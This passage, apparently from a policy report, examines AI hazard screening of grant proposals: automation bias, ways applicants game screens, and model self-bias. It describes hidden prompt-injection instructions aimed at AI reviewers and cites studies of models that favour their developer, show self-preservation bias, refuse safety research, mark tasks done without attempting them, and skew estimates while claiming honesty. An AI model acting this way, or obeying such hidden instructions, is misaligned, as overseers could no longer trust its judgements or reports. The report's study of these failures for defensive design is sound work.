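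Training is not a complete remedy. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those randomly assigned to see advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower. People may also not notice when AI advice misleads them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI advice improved the accuracy of 65 and worsened that of 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did.

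A screen's good record can make its errors more dangerous, because reviewers come to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. A reviewer who sees about 1,900 clean results for every missed hazard would have far more reason to trust the screen than the radiologists had to trust the suggestions.

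A 2025 survey, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, is more reassuring. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because many of the other participants were paid online workers with little reason to check the advice. Hazard reviewers would be experts, but they would also be busy and rarely find anything.

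There is less evidence about clean results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring tasks have overlooked problems that older automated systems failed to flag. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence of safety. They expect it to grow as people come to trust a system, and to be hard to detect because the records will show only that a person missed something. They have not tested this theory, but it is plausible, and even a moderate effect would matter. If reviewers caught 40% of the hazards the model had cleared instead of 80%, they would miss three hazards instead of one in the arrangement where people read every proposal.

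### What reduces over-trust

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Karraz and Shahin object that this cannot help with a clean result, because there is no recommendation to respond to. That is true if reviewers read only the flagged proposals. But if they read every proposal, the funder can hide both flags and clean results until each reviewer has recorded a judgement.

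Showing evidence without a verdict also seems to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI fact-checker's work to people. Showing only the evidence and search results was the one method that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. When *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, they did much better on questions the model had answered correctly but did not improve meaningfully on the rest. For a hazard screen, this suggests showing reviewers every proposal's passages on release, safeguards and access to tools before revealing the score.

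A funder can also mix a few invented hazardous proposals into the reviewers' ordinary work. This would give the reviewers something to find and show whether they still catch 80% of hazards when the model has given a clean result.

### When nobody would otherwise look

Much AI research gets no hazard review, so it would be unfair to compare a screen only with careful experts who read everything. In the funder's case, having people read just the flagged proposals catches 36 hazardous proposals that would otherwise have gone ahead.

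Even a required review may be cursory. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied Los Angeles debt cases in which the court could rule against people who had not responded. Court attorneys had about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none, though the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

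Researchers built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to check each requirement and quote the relevant evidence, then tested it with 66 law students. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Those randomly assigned to use the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They sometimes accepted its mistakes but caught most of them. The assistant helped most when students had to find a fact in a long file. It did not help them detect gaps in the record of who had owned a debt, which took more reasoning. Students caught only half of the six defects of this kind, with or without the assistant.

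The trials for ethics boards found a similar gap between models' ability to find information and their ability to judge it. A funder with no reviewers could still use a model to find facts, such as a planned open release, as long as the funder records a clean result as "not flagged by the model, not read by a person" and never as "reviewed".

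## How can applicants game the screen?

Applicants game a screen when they change what the screening model reads without changing the hazardous work they plan to do. Nobody appears to have counted hazardous proposals disguised this way, but there is good evidence from related cases. Some researchers have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and a US medical school has built software that helps applicants avoid words that could lose them a grant.

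### Honest changes and concealment

Suppose a screening model flags the vaccine team's plan because of the open release. The team could respond in four ways.

| Response | Does the plan become safer? | Does the funder get a truer picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the model to registered vaccine researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the open release, but explain why the benefits justify it | No | Yes |
| Keep the open release, but describe it more vaguely | No | No |
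| Keep the open release, but delete the sentence about it | No | No |

The first two responses are honest, while the other two are concealment. A screen is meant to produce the first. One useful way to tell honesty from concealment is to ask whether the team would mind the funder seeing both drafts.

Rewording or omission alone is weak evidence of bad faith. A computer-security researcher might replace the word "exploit" because language models are known to flag harmless uses of it. A biologist might leave out a method because the details would be dangerous if they leaked, and could offer them to reviewers in a confidential annex. A funder should therefore ask about a suspicious gap before treating it as misconduct.

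### GrantCheck and the discouraged words

*GrantCheck* (Shi, Oztekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at the University of Massachusetts Chan Medical School after new federal and state policies began to discourage terms related to subjects such as diversity, gender identity and climate change. Such a term alone could delay an application or get it rejected before any scientist judged it, so the tool flags every listed term regardless of context.

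A researcher uploads a draft, and ordinary search software looks for 238 words and phrases. It copies out each sentence that contains one, and a language model suggests a replacement. If the software finds a listed term in the suggestion, it discards the suggestion and reports that there is no safe alternative. The researcher decides which changes to accept.

In a test on five documents, GrantCheck caught 16 of 22 listed terms (73% sensitivity) with no false alarms. GPT-4o, which had to search the whole document itself, caught nine and raised 11 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 13 with one false alarm, which was not significantly worse than GrantCheck. GrantCheck missed most of the other terms when a long list of flagged sentences overloaded its language model, which then made no suggestion for some of the sentences. The researcher could still see those terms in the search results.

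Some replacements kept the meaning better than others. Users liked "broad representation" as a substitute for "diversity", but objected when the tool changed "women's health" to "midwifery health", which is a different subject.

Shi and colleagues published their account of GrantCheck in November 2025, about ten months after President Trump's order against diversity programmes. The university compiled its own list of terms, mostly from a Senate document, because some had only been discouraged informally. It added "vaccine hesitancy" and "vaccine uptake" after reports linked them to cancelled grants. GrantCheck received 128 requests for access within a month of launching.

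It would be unfair to call this cheating, because the policies penalised words that often describe good research. But applicants with dangerous projects could respond to a hazard screen the same way. If the screen relied on a list of words, its designers should expect applicants to work around it within months, even if the list were secret.

### Rewording and redrafting

A language model can recognise a hazard that no listed word describes, but wording still affects its judgement. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested the effect of rewriting abstracts without changing the science. The strongest method raised acceptance ratings by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded about 38% of the time overall, and more than half the time when the original AI review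 had recommended rejection. The method cost about $1 per paper and did not require knowing which model would review it. The rewritten abstracts were also hard to distinguish from ones that had been edited in the ordinary way.

Both reviewers were small, cheap models, and they judged quality rather than danger. A hazard score may be harder to shift if the rewritten plan still contains the dangerous facts. But a change of one point could easily move a proposal across a threshold.

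Software that measures a proposal's subject may be harder to fool. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* used such software to measure how closely grant abstracts resembled recently funded work. When a language model rewrote abstracts from 2021, the average score barely changed. A funder could use a similar measure to flag proposals on sensitive subjects for human review, even if they are mildly worded. The funder would first need to test the measure on deliberately disguised proposals, because the rewriting in that study was not designed to deceive.

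Applicants can also test each draft on a publicly available model and keep revising until the model no longer flags it. Suppose a screen has a 90% chance of flagging any draft of a hazardous plan, and the results are independent. After ten drafts, there is about a 65% chance that at least one has passed.

Applicants can revise a flagged proposal until it passes. A funder can prevent this on its own system by keeping every version and sending the proposal to a person if any version was flagged, but it can't see drafts tested elsewhere. Using several models makes the screen harder to game, although a draft that gets past one model is more likely to get past the next because the models share errors.

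### How many applications involve AI?

AI tools let applicants redraft proposals with little effort, and their use is now common. The National Science Centre (NCN), a Polish research funder, surveyed principal investigators who had applied to it over two years. NCN (2026) reported that 42% had used generative AI, most often to edit their language. Some respondents worried that if AI also judged proposals, applicants would write to "please the algorithm", stuff their proposals with keywords or hide instructions in them.

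*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* estimated AI use from the words in US grant abstracts. Recent abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI had apparently modified around 10–15% of the sentences. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use, even among proposals by the same researcher, but there was no such link at NSF. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, and its unfunded proposals came from only two universities.

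Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that both agencies rely on human reviewers, as far as the researchers know. Yifan Qian, one of the researchers, speculated that AI helps applicants fit the template that NIH reviewers reward. If so, AI-polished text can influence human reviewers as well as models.

Applications to 12 funders also rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reported that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who conducted the research, think AI is a likely cause but can't yet prove it. A hazard screen therefore has more applications to check, and fewer of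 them look careless.

NIH does not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce". Even a perfectly enforced ban would do little for safety, because an honest team may use AI to correct its English and a dishonest team can write without it. For the same reason, a screen should not treat AI-written prose as a warning sign.

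### Missing details and split projects

Leaving out a detail may work better than rewording it, since models are poor at noticing what a text omits. A funder can require answers about release, testing and agents' access, and should score a missing answer as the riskiest answer. Otherwise, a team that admits to an open release would look more dangerous than a team that says nothing. NeurIPS (2026) similarly tells reviewers in its handbook that authors should generally be rewarded for being open about possible harm.

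Requiring answers also means that applicants who conceal something must sign a false statement rather than simply leave it out. US biosecurity policy sets heavy penalties for false attestations, but penalties deter people only if the lie might be discovered. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers required authors to declare their AI use and attest that it was limited to minor editing. The organisers then ran a commercial AI detector on the submissions. According to NeurIPS, they rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and concluded that relying on authors' declarations was "insufficient". In 22 of those cases, the detector had flagged at least half the text, although the authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration.

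A funder can check some promises by comparing the proposal with the work the team later does. If the vaccine team promised to restrict its model, a quick search would show whether anyone can download it. But if anyone can, strangers may already have copies, so the funder should check before release and hold back part of the grant until it has.

Talking to applicants can reveal problems earlier. UK Research and Innovation said it planned to use interviews or other in-person checks for some higher-risk awards from October 2026. A team that had left out its release plan would have to answer a direct question about it. Rees and Wilsdon also suggest using AI to check whether an application fits the researcher's record. This could expose an odd change of direction, but they acknowledge that it could also disadvantage newcomers.

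Random audits make lying riskier. If a funder audits 10% of projects and its auditors detect half of the false statements in those projects, a single lie has a 5% chance of being caught. That risk may deter a university with a large research budget, but perhaps not someone determined to build a weapon.

Splitting a project into harmless-looking parts is harder to detect. If a team divided its work into five proposals, the same funder would have a 41% chance of auditing at least one, but the auditor might find nothing wrong with that part without seeing the other four.

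Conferences face a similar problem when authors divide one piece of research into many papers. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors who submit several papers on related topics to discuss each paper in the others and supply copies, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. If they don't, the conference may reject everything they submitted. A funder could require a signed list of related applications, including those to other funders. The funder would still rely on the applicant to disclose any part that a company paid for privately.

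### Hidden instructions

Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. People can't see this text on the page, but software extracts it with the rest, and a language model may then treat it as an instruction rather than as part of the paper. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Its reporters found 17 such preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*. A few days later, Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 on arXiv and none on four other preprint servers, including bioRxiv. Lin's counts are minimums because he searched for known phrases and would have missed unfamiliar ones.

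One defence was that the instructions were traps for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because a genuine trap could use a neutral instruction, and these instructions all favoured the authors.

The practice has since spread. Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025, but Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that some had appeared in them by November 2026. That month the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper containing hidden instructions, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). In the United States, a person suing without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings and hid more after being caught (Techdirt's *prompt injection*).

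Conferences have become stricter. In July 2025, ICML's *Publication Ethics* called hidden instructions meant to win a good review scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use AI for their reviews. It compared the instructions to a bribe offered to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. ICML had found hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers but let the papers stay because the conference was about a week away. Under the 2026 rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a paper with such instructions can get everything its authors submitted rejected, whether or not they all knew. NeurIPS also prohibits the practice.

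The evidence on whether hidden instructions work is mixed. Lin cites an experiment in which they raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own brief test, they had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. That is mildly encouraging for hazard screening, where the funder asks the model to find problems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant, so a funder should test any model it plans to use.

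The best defence is to give the model only what a person can see. Software can turn each page into an image, read the visible words from it and compare them with the text stored in the file. PhantomLint does this, though *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes it as potentially expensive to run on a large scale. A funder with 10,000 proposals should find the cost easier to bear than a preprint server would. A person should review any mismatch, since some hidden text is innocent.

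### Should the criteria be secret?

Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for applicants to write proposals that satisfy them artificially. But it also prevents honest applicants from knowing what to fix, and leaves those who are wrongly flagged with no basis for an appeal. The scholars who lost humanities grants because of ChatGPT's one-line answers were in a similar position.

A secret check can still catch careless people after it becomes public, though it will probably miss careful ones. The organisers of the ICML 2026 conference hid an instruction in every paper that told a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that most of the leading models they tested followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The check caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not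 to use AI, even though it was easy to evade and was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers.

NeurIPS used a similar trap later in 2026 and declined to discuss it in detail, saying that doing so would erode "the effectiveness of this intervention", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Reviewers found the instructions anyway. One of them, Sören Auer, sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made some of the hidden text visible. He at first rejected an innocent paper because he assumed that its authors had inserted the text. He objected to treating reviewers "as suspects". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported overwhelming support for it among researchers.

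GrantCheck suggests that unclear rules can also make researchers too cautious. The university had no authoritative list, so it added terms that it only suspected were a problem, and its researchers may now avoid words that no official would have objected to. A secret hazard screen could similarly discourage legitimate work on viruses or computer security.

A funder should publish its definition of a hazard, the information it requires and the consequences of a flag. It can keep the exact prompt, the choice of models and the test cases secret, and audit projects at random. Secrecy offers limited protection, since Gal's abstracts were rewritten without knowledge of the model and still worked, but it does honest applicants little harm. When a proposal is flagged, the funder should explain the concern without revealing the score, and let the applicants reply to a person.

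Publishing the screening criteria makes the most sense if most hazardous plans come from teams that haven't noticed the danger, because those teams will use the guidance to make their work safer. The case for publishing is weaker if many applicants are hiding something. Nobody knows how many applicants fall into each group, and successful concealment goes unrecorded. The closest public evidence comes from Anthropic's biology cases, in which a researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague.

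A funder could at least measure how vulnerable its screen is. It could ask specialists to disguise known hazardous plans under secure conditions, then compare the screen's sensitivity on the original and disguised versions. If five of the 50 hazardous proposals in the earlier example were disguised and the screen caught only one of those five, its overall sensitivity would fall only from 90% to about 83%, but the four disguised proposals it missed would come from applicants who had deliberately hidden the hazard.

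## Can a model fairly judge research that affects it or its developer?

A language model should not be the only reviewer of research that affects it or its developer. Models from several companies are slightly biased towards their own developer when they give advice or discuss the news, and their answers usually don't disclose this. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same bias occurs when they score research proposals for hazards.

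### What counts as a stake

Here, a model has a stake in a decision if its answers lean systematically towards some outcomes for reasons unrelated to the task. It does not need to have feelings or want anything. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out over many proposals, this bias persists.

| Kind of stake | A proposal that might reveal it | Likely error in the hazard score |
|---|---|---|
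| The developer's interests | A study of security flaws in the developer's products | Too high |
| Changes to the model, limits on it or its replacement | A plan to train successor models to accept shutdown | Too high |
| Text by the model itself or a related one | A plan that the same model drafted | Too low |
| Moral or political views | A plan for military drones | Either |

Human reviewers work under conflict-of-interest rules, such as those for US institutional review boards and for university committees under the July 2026 biosecurity policy. These rules can work without proof that a reviewer was unfair, which would be very hard to get in a single case. A funder could apply a similar rule to language models because, although a model has no shares or salary, its developer is known.

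A funder can also have a model assess the same proposal a thousand times from scratch, with one detail changed. A human reviewer can't do this because they would remember the earlier versions.

### Tilts towards the developer

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, ran each version many times and compared the results. They use "value leakage" to mean a model's own preferences shifting its answers against the user's wishes.

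In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company, either Anthropic or a competitor, asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which made the investment look safer. GPT models showed no tilt towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google, its developer.

Some models reasonably read the question as being about the particular company. A second test ruled out that reading. The user quoted a sceptical post that only tagged a company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers that favoured Anthropic.

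The job-offer test is closer to screening in which the model must justify its scores. A user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. All the Claude models presented the research as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. GPT models again showed no bias.

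Claude Fable 5 did this partly through its choice of papers. One paper, about how employees can make a dull job more interesting, appeared in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer but only 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. A screening model could select evidence from a proposal in the same way. Even if every passage it quoted were accurate, a reviewer who read only those passages would get a biased picture.

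For the grading test, Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of questions, each with four answers, and asked them to pick the best answer to each. The same model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. On mathematics questions, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex had no such preference on mathematics but favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions.

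Users would rarely have known that the models might be biased. Neither agent mentioned the labels or any possible bias in 500 grading runs. Most models in the job-offer test mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time. The exception was Fable 5, which mentioned a conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. In the bubble test, Claude models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but rarely admitted that it had changed their estimate.

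When the researchers told the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's did not. Both became unbiased when the instruction specified the question and answer columns. A funder would be safer removing the names itself than trusting a model to ignore them.

Betley and colleagues caution that many of the effects were small and that they didn't test high-stakes work. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models and chose tests partly because they produced a tilt in those models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies. A model with no measured tilt may lack the preference being tested. The researchers looked for signs that models would deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities and found none.

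A larger experiment did find a bias in OpenAI's models. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was, from 1 to 5. The analysis adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was to companies in general.

Converted to that five-point scale, models' bias toward their own developer was about 0.6 points for xAI, 0.3 for DeepSeek, 0.2 for Anthropic and 0.1 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no evidence of this bias. At each of the four companies whose models did, the newest model was the least biased. This could mean that newer models are fairer, or that they are better at recognising tests.

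These tilts are smaller than the overall difference in severity between the two OpenAI models in the screen of biology preprints. But lowering the threshold would not correct for a model's leniency towards only one company, although it can correct for leniency towards everyone.

Finke and Casper also found at least 23 answers in which Claude models suspected they were being tested because a story had appeared after their training ended. In one answer, the model said the user might be showing it fabricated documents about Anthropic. Safety proposals often cite recent incidents, so a screening model may need the original reports as well as the applicant's summary of them.

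### Research that would restrict or replace the model

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has twice tested how models behave when asked to help with safety research. In the earlier study, by Souly and colleagues, two Claude models from 2025 often refused, sometimes because they objected to being involved in their own training.

The researchers also varied whether the project would change the model doing the work or a different one. The overall refusal rate was about the same in both cases, though it should have been higher when the model itself was the target if self-protection had caused the refusals. The purpose of the research mattered far more. The models sometimes argued that an AI system's self-preservation was valid and worth keeping. A screening model that applied this view could give shutdown research too high a hazard score, whichever company's model was involved.

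When working without a user, the same two models often marked a task as finished without attempting it. A completed form therefore does not prove that a screening model has assessed the proposal.

The later study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. None sabotaged the research spontaneously. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the newest of the four, almost never refused to help. When the researchers started a model partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

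This is good evidence that the 2025 refusals were not a permanent feature of Claude models. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which describes the earlier study, adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success.

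*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested models' judgement instead of their willingness to help. The researchers gave a model the benchmark results of two AI systems and asked whether to replace the old one with the new one, which always had a better average score. The model played the old system in one version of each scenario and the new system in the other. They counted how often it recommended keeping the old system when playing that system but replacing it when playing the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the scenarios.

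In a third version, models were asked for an outsider's opinion. Their answers mostly matched those they gave as the new system, so the distortion came mainly from answers given as the old system, which favored keeping it. The distortion was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, where a reasonable person could have chosen either. Borderline proposals would leave similar room for bias in a screen.

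Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. But in another test, which used real benchmark results, it agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including weaker ones. A screening model that did this might miss problems in a plan to replace it. The roles in the main test were also fictional, so some models may only have been playing the part they were given.

### Text by the same model

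Many applicants use AI to draft proposals, so a screening model will sometimes read its own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied models that check a text against separate criteria, the format a hazard screen would use. They began with code because software can check whether it passes a test.

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. This ratio makes the bias look larger than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and the ratio compares two small error rates. On a set of instruction-following tasks, bias toward a model's own work was statistically clear for only two of 12 models. Using a panel of models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

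Pombal and colleagues also examined medical answers, where the criteria were more subjective. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that described faults than on those that described merits. That is a bad sign for hazard screening, because hazard rubrics mostly describe faults.

Much of the apparent self-preference may come from uncertainty rather than bias. A model that gets a hard question wrong is also likely to be unsure which of two answers is better, so it may choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judges often preferred that one too, and uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. Most of the models tested were several generations old.

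*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models and removed writing style from the comparison. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten scored the selections. When the models weren't told who had made each selection, they showed no preference for their own after adjusting for quality. But they scored the same selection about 0.4 points higher, out of seven, when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

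This is the best argument for hiding authorship from the screening model. It also means an applicant might gain by claiming that the model wrote the plan, so the funder should delete any such claim before the model sees it.

Models may also favour AI-written text in general. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Scores were higher in reviews written with AI help than in human reviews, by 0.63 points for papers that also had AI help and 0.25 points for human-written papers. These are raw averages, so differences between the papers could explain some of the gap.

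In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5.5 review human papers and AI-written papers on the same topics. It scored the AI-written ones higher, although human judges did not prefer them. It also kept giving low scores to human papers about subjects such as risk and fairness, which the human judges considered valuable. GPT-5.5 was not favouring its own text, because DeepSeek models had written the AI papers, using predicted results instead of real experiments. All these scores were for quality, and nobody knows whether a model would also rate a polished proposal as less dangerous.

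### Moral views and the threshold

Models also have biases unrelated to themselves or their developer. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. They set the threshold at the model's usual answer, so an unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

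In one run, only an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. A hazard screen also has a threshold, and a model that knows a score of 3 leads to a review could adjust its scores in the same way. The funder should therefore give the model the definition of each score but not the threshold.

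The funder should also use ordinary software, rather than a language model, to choose proposals for random audits. When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to pick at random between two leisure activities, how often it picked each one correlated at 0.82 with its stated preferences.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models recommend AI prominently when people ask for advice on investments, studies or careers. The models also raised their salary estimates by about 10% when only the job title changed to an AI-related one. If models overrate the benefits of AI research in the same way, a screen that weighs benefits against risks will be too lenient. It would be better to have the model score only the hazards and have people judge the benefits.

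### A swap test for proposals

None of these studies asked a model to screen research proposals for hazards, but a funder could test that with the same method.

Suppose a university team wants to train the successors of a widely used AI model to accept shutdown. The team will give AI agents thousands of simulated tasks, interrupt them at random and reward those that stop at once. It will work in a closed test setting and publish the method. The plan carries some risk, since an attacker might learn how to switch off a system that a hospital depends on, so a fair hazard score would be above zero.

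The funder prepares two versions of the plan that are identical except that the team will train successors to Model A in one and successors to Model B, a competitor's model, in the other. Models A and B, along with Model C from a third company, score each version many times, with only one version shown per session. The average scores below are invented.

| Screening model | Plan for A's successors | Plan for B's successors | Difference |
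|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

All three models rate the plan for Model A's successors as more hazardous than the other version. That could be justified, for example if more hospitals use Model A. Model C's difference of 0.2 is an estimate of the justified difference, because neither version concerns Model C's developer. Model B has the same difference and so shows no bias. Model A's difference is 0.4 larger, which is enough to push its rating of the plan for its own successors over a threshold of 3.

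A handful of runs could not establish this. If a model's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of about one point, the funder would need roughly 200 runs of each version by both A and C for an 80% chance of detecting an extra 0.4 points. It should spread these runs over many different proposals, because a tilt on one proposal might come from its wording. The same test works for the developer's interests if the funder swaps the name of the company that the research would benefit or embarrass.

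Swapping names would not reveal whether a model objects to shutdown training for any AI system, as the refusals in the earlier UK study suggest. To test for this, the funder needs a second plan with the opposite aim, such as training agents to continue through interruptions so that a network fault doesn't ruin a long task. The second plan should score higher because a system that is harder to stop is more dangerous, so the funder would ask experts to score both plans for comparison. If the experts score the second plan two points higher than the first and the model scores it only half a point higher, the model is too harsh on shutdown, too lenient on persistence, or both.

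The funder should count refusals separately, since leaving them out would hide the strongest objections. It should also mix the test plans with ordinary proposals, to make the test harder for the model to recognise. It should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

### What a funder can do about a stake

The easiest remedy is to replace the names of companies and models with neutral labels. This won't always work, because a detailed plan may reveal whose model it concerns. The labels can also hide who will receive the results, which a reviewer needs to know, so a person should see the full version.

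Another remedy is recusal, in which a competitor's model screens any proposal that affects the first model's developer. A funder would have to define "affect" narrowly, because many AI projects use some company's model as a tool, and a rule that covered all of them could leave no model eligible. The competitor's model may also have the opposite bias and judge the developer's research too harshly. Using two models from rival companies, and having a person read any proposal on which they disagree, would be safer than using one.

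Neither remedy deals with research that would restrict AI systems in general. A plan to make all advanced models accept shutdown affects every model that could screen it, so models from rival companies might share the same bias and agree with each other. People should read every proposal of this kind, whatever the models' scores. These could include plans to change how developers train, monitor, shut down or replace advanced models. A question on the application form should identify them, because a model with a stake in the outcome should not decide which proposals it may judge.

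Human experts have stakes too. A professor may own shares in an AI company, advise one, or compete with the applicants for the same grant. Someone who has spent ten years on a rival shutdown method may be less fair than any model. A person's bias is also much harder to measure than a model's. If the only available expert has an obvious conflict of interest, a model that has passed a swap test could well be the fairer reviewer.

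Experts have different stakes, so a funder can choose a panel whose members' interests conflict with one another. Finke and Casper point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a bias against shutdown research would affect every funder that uses the model, whereas a biased professor affects only one panel.

The hardest case is an AI company that screens its own research with its own model. The staff who check the results also depend on the company's success, and the company may not want to show its plans to a competitor's model. Much of its work involves changing or replacing its models, so more plans could need human review than its staff can read. The company could reserve full human review for plans that affect oversight or shutdown, and pay outside experts, under a confidentiality agreement, to read a random sample of the rest.
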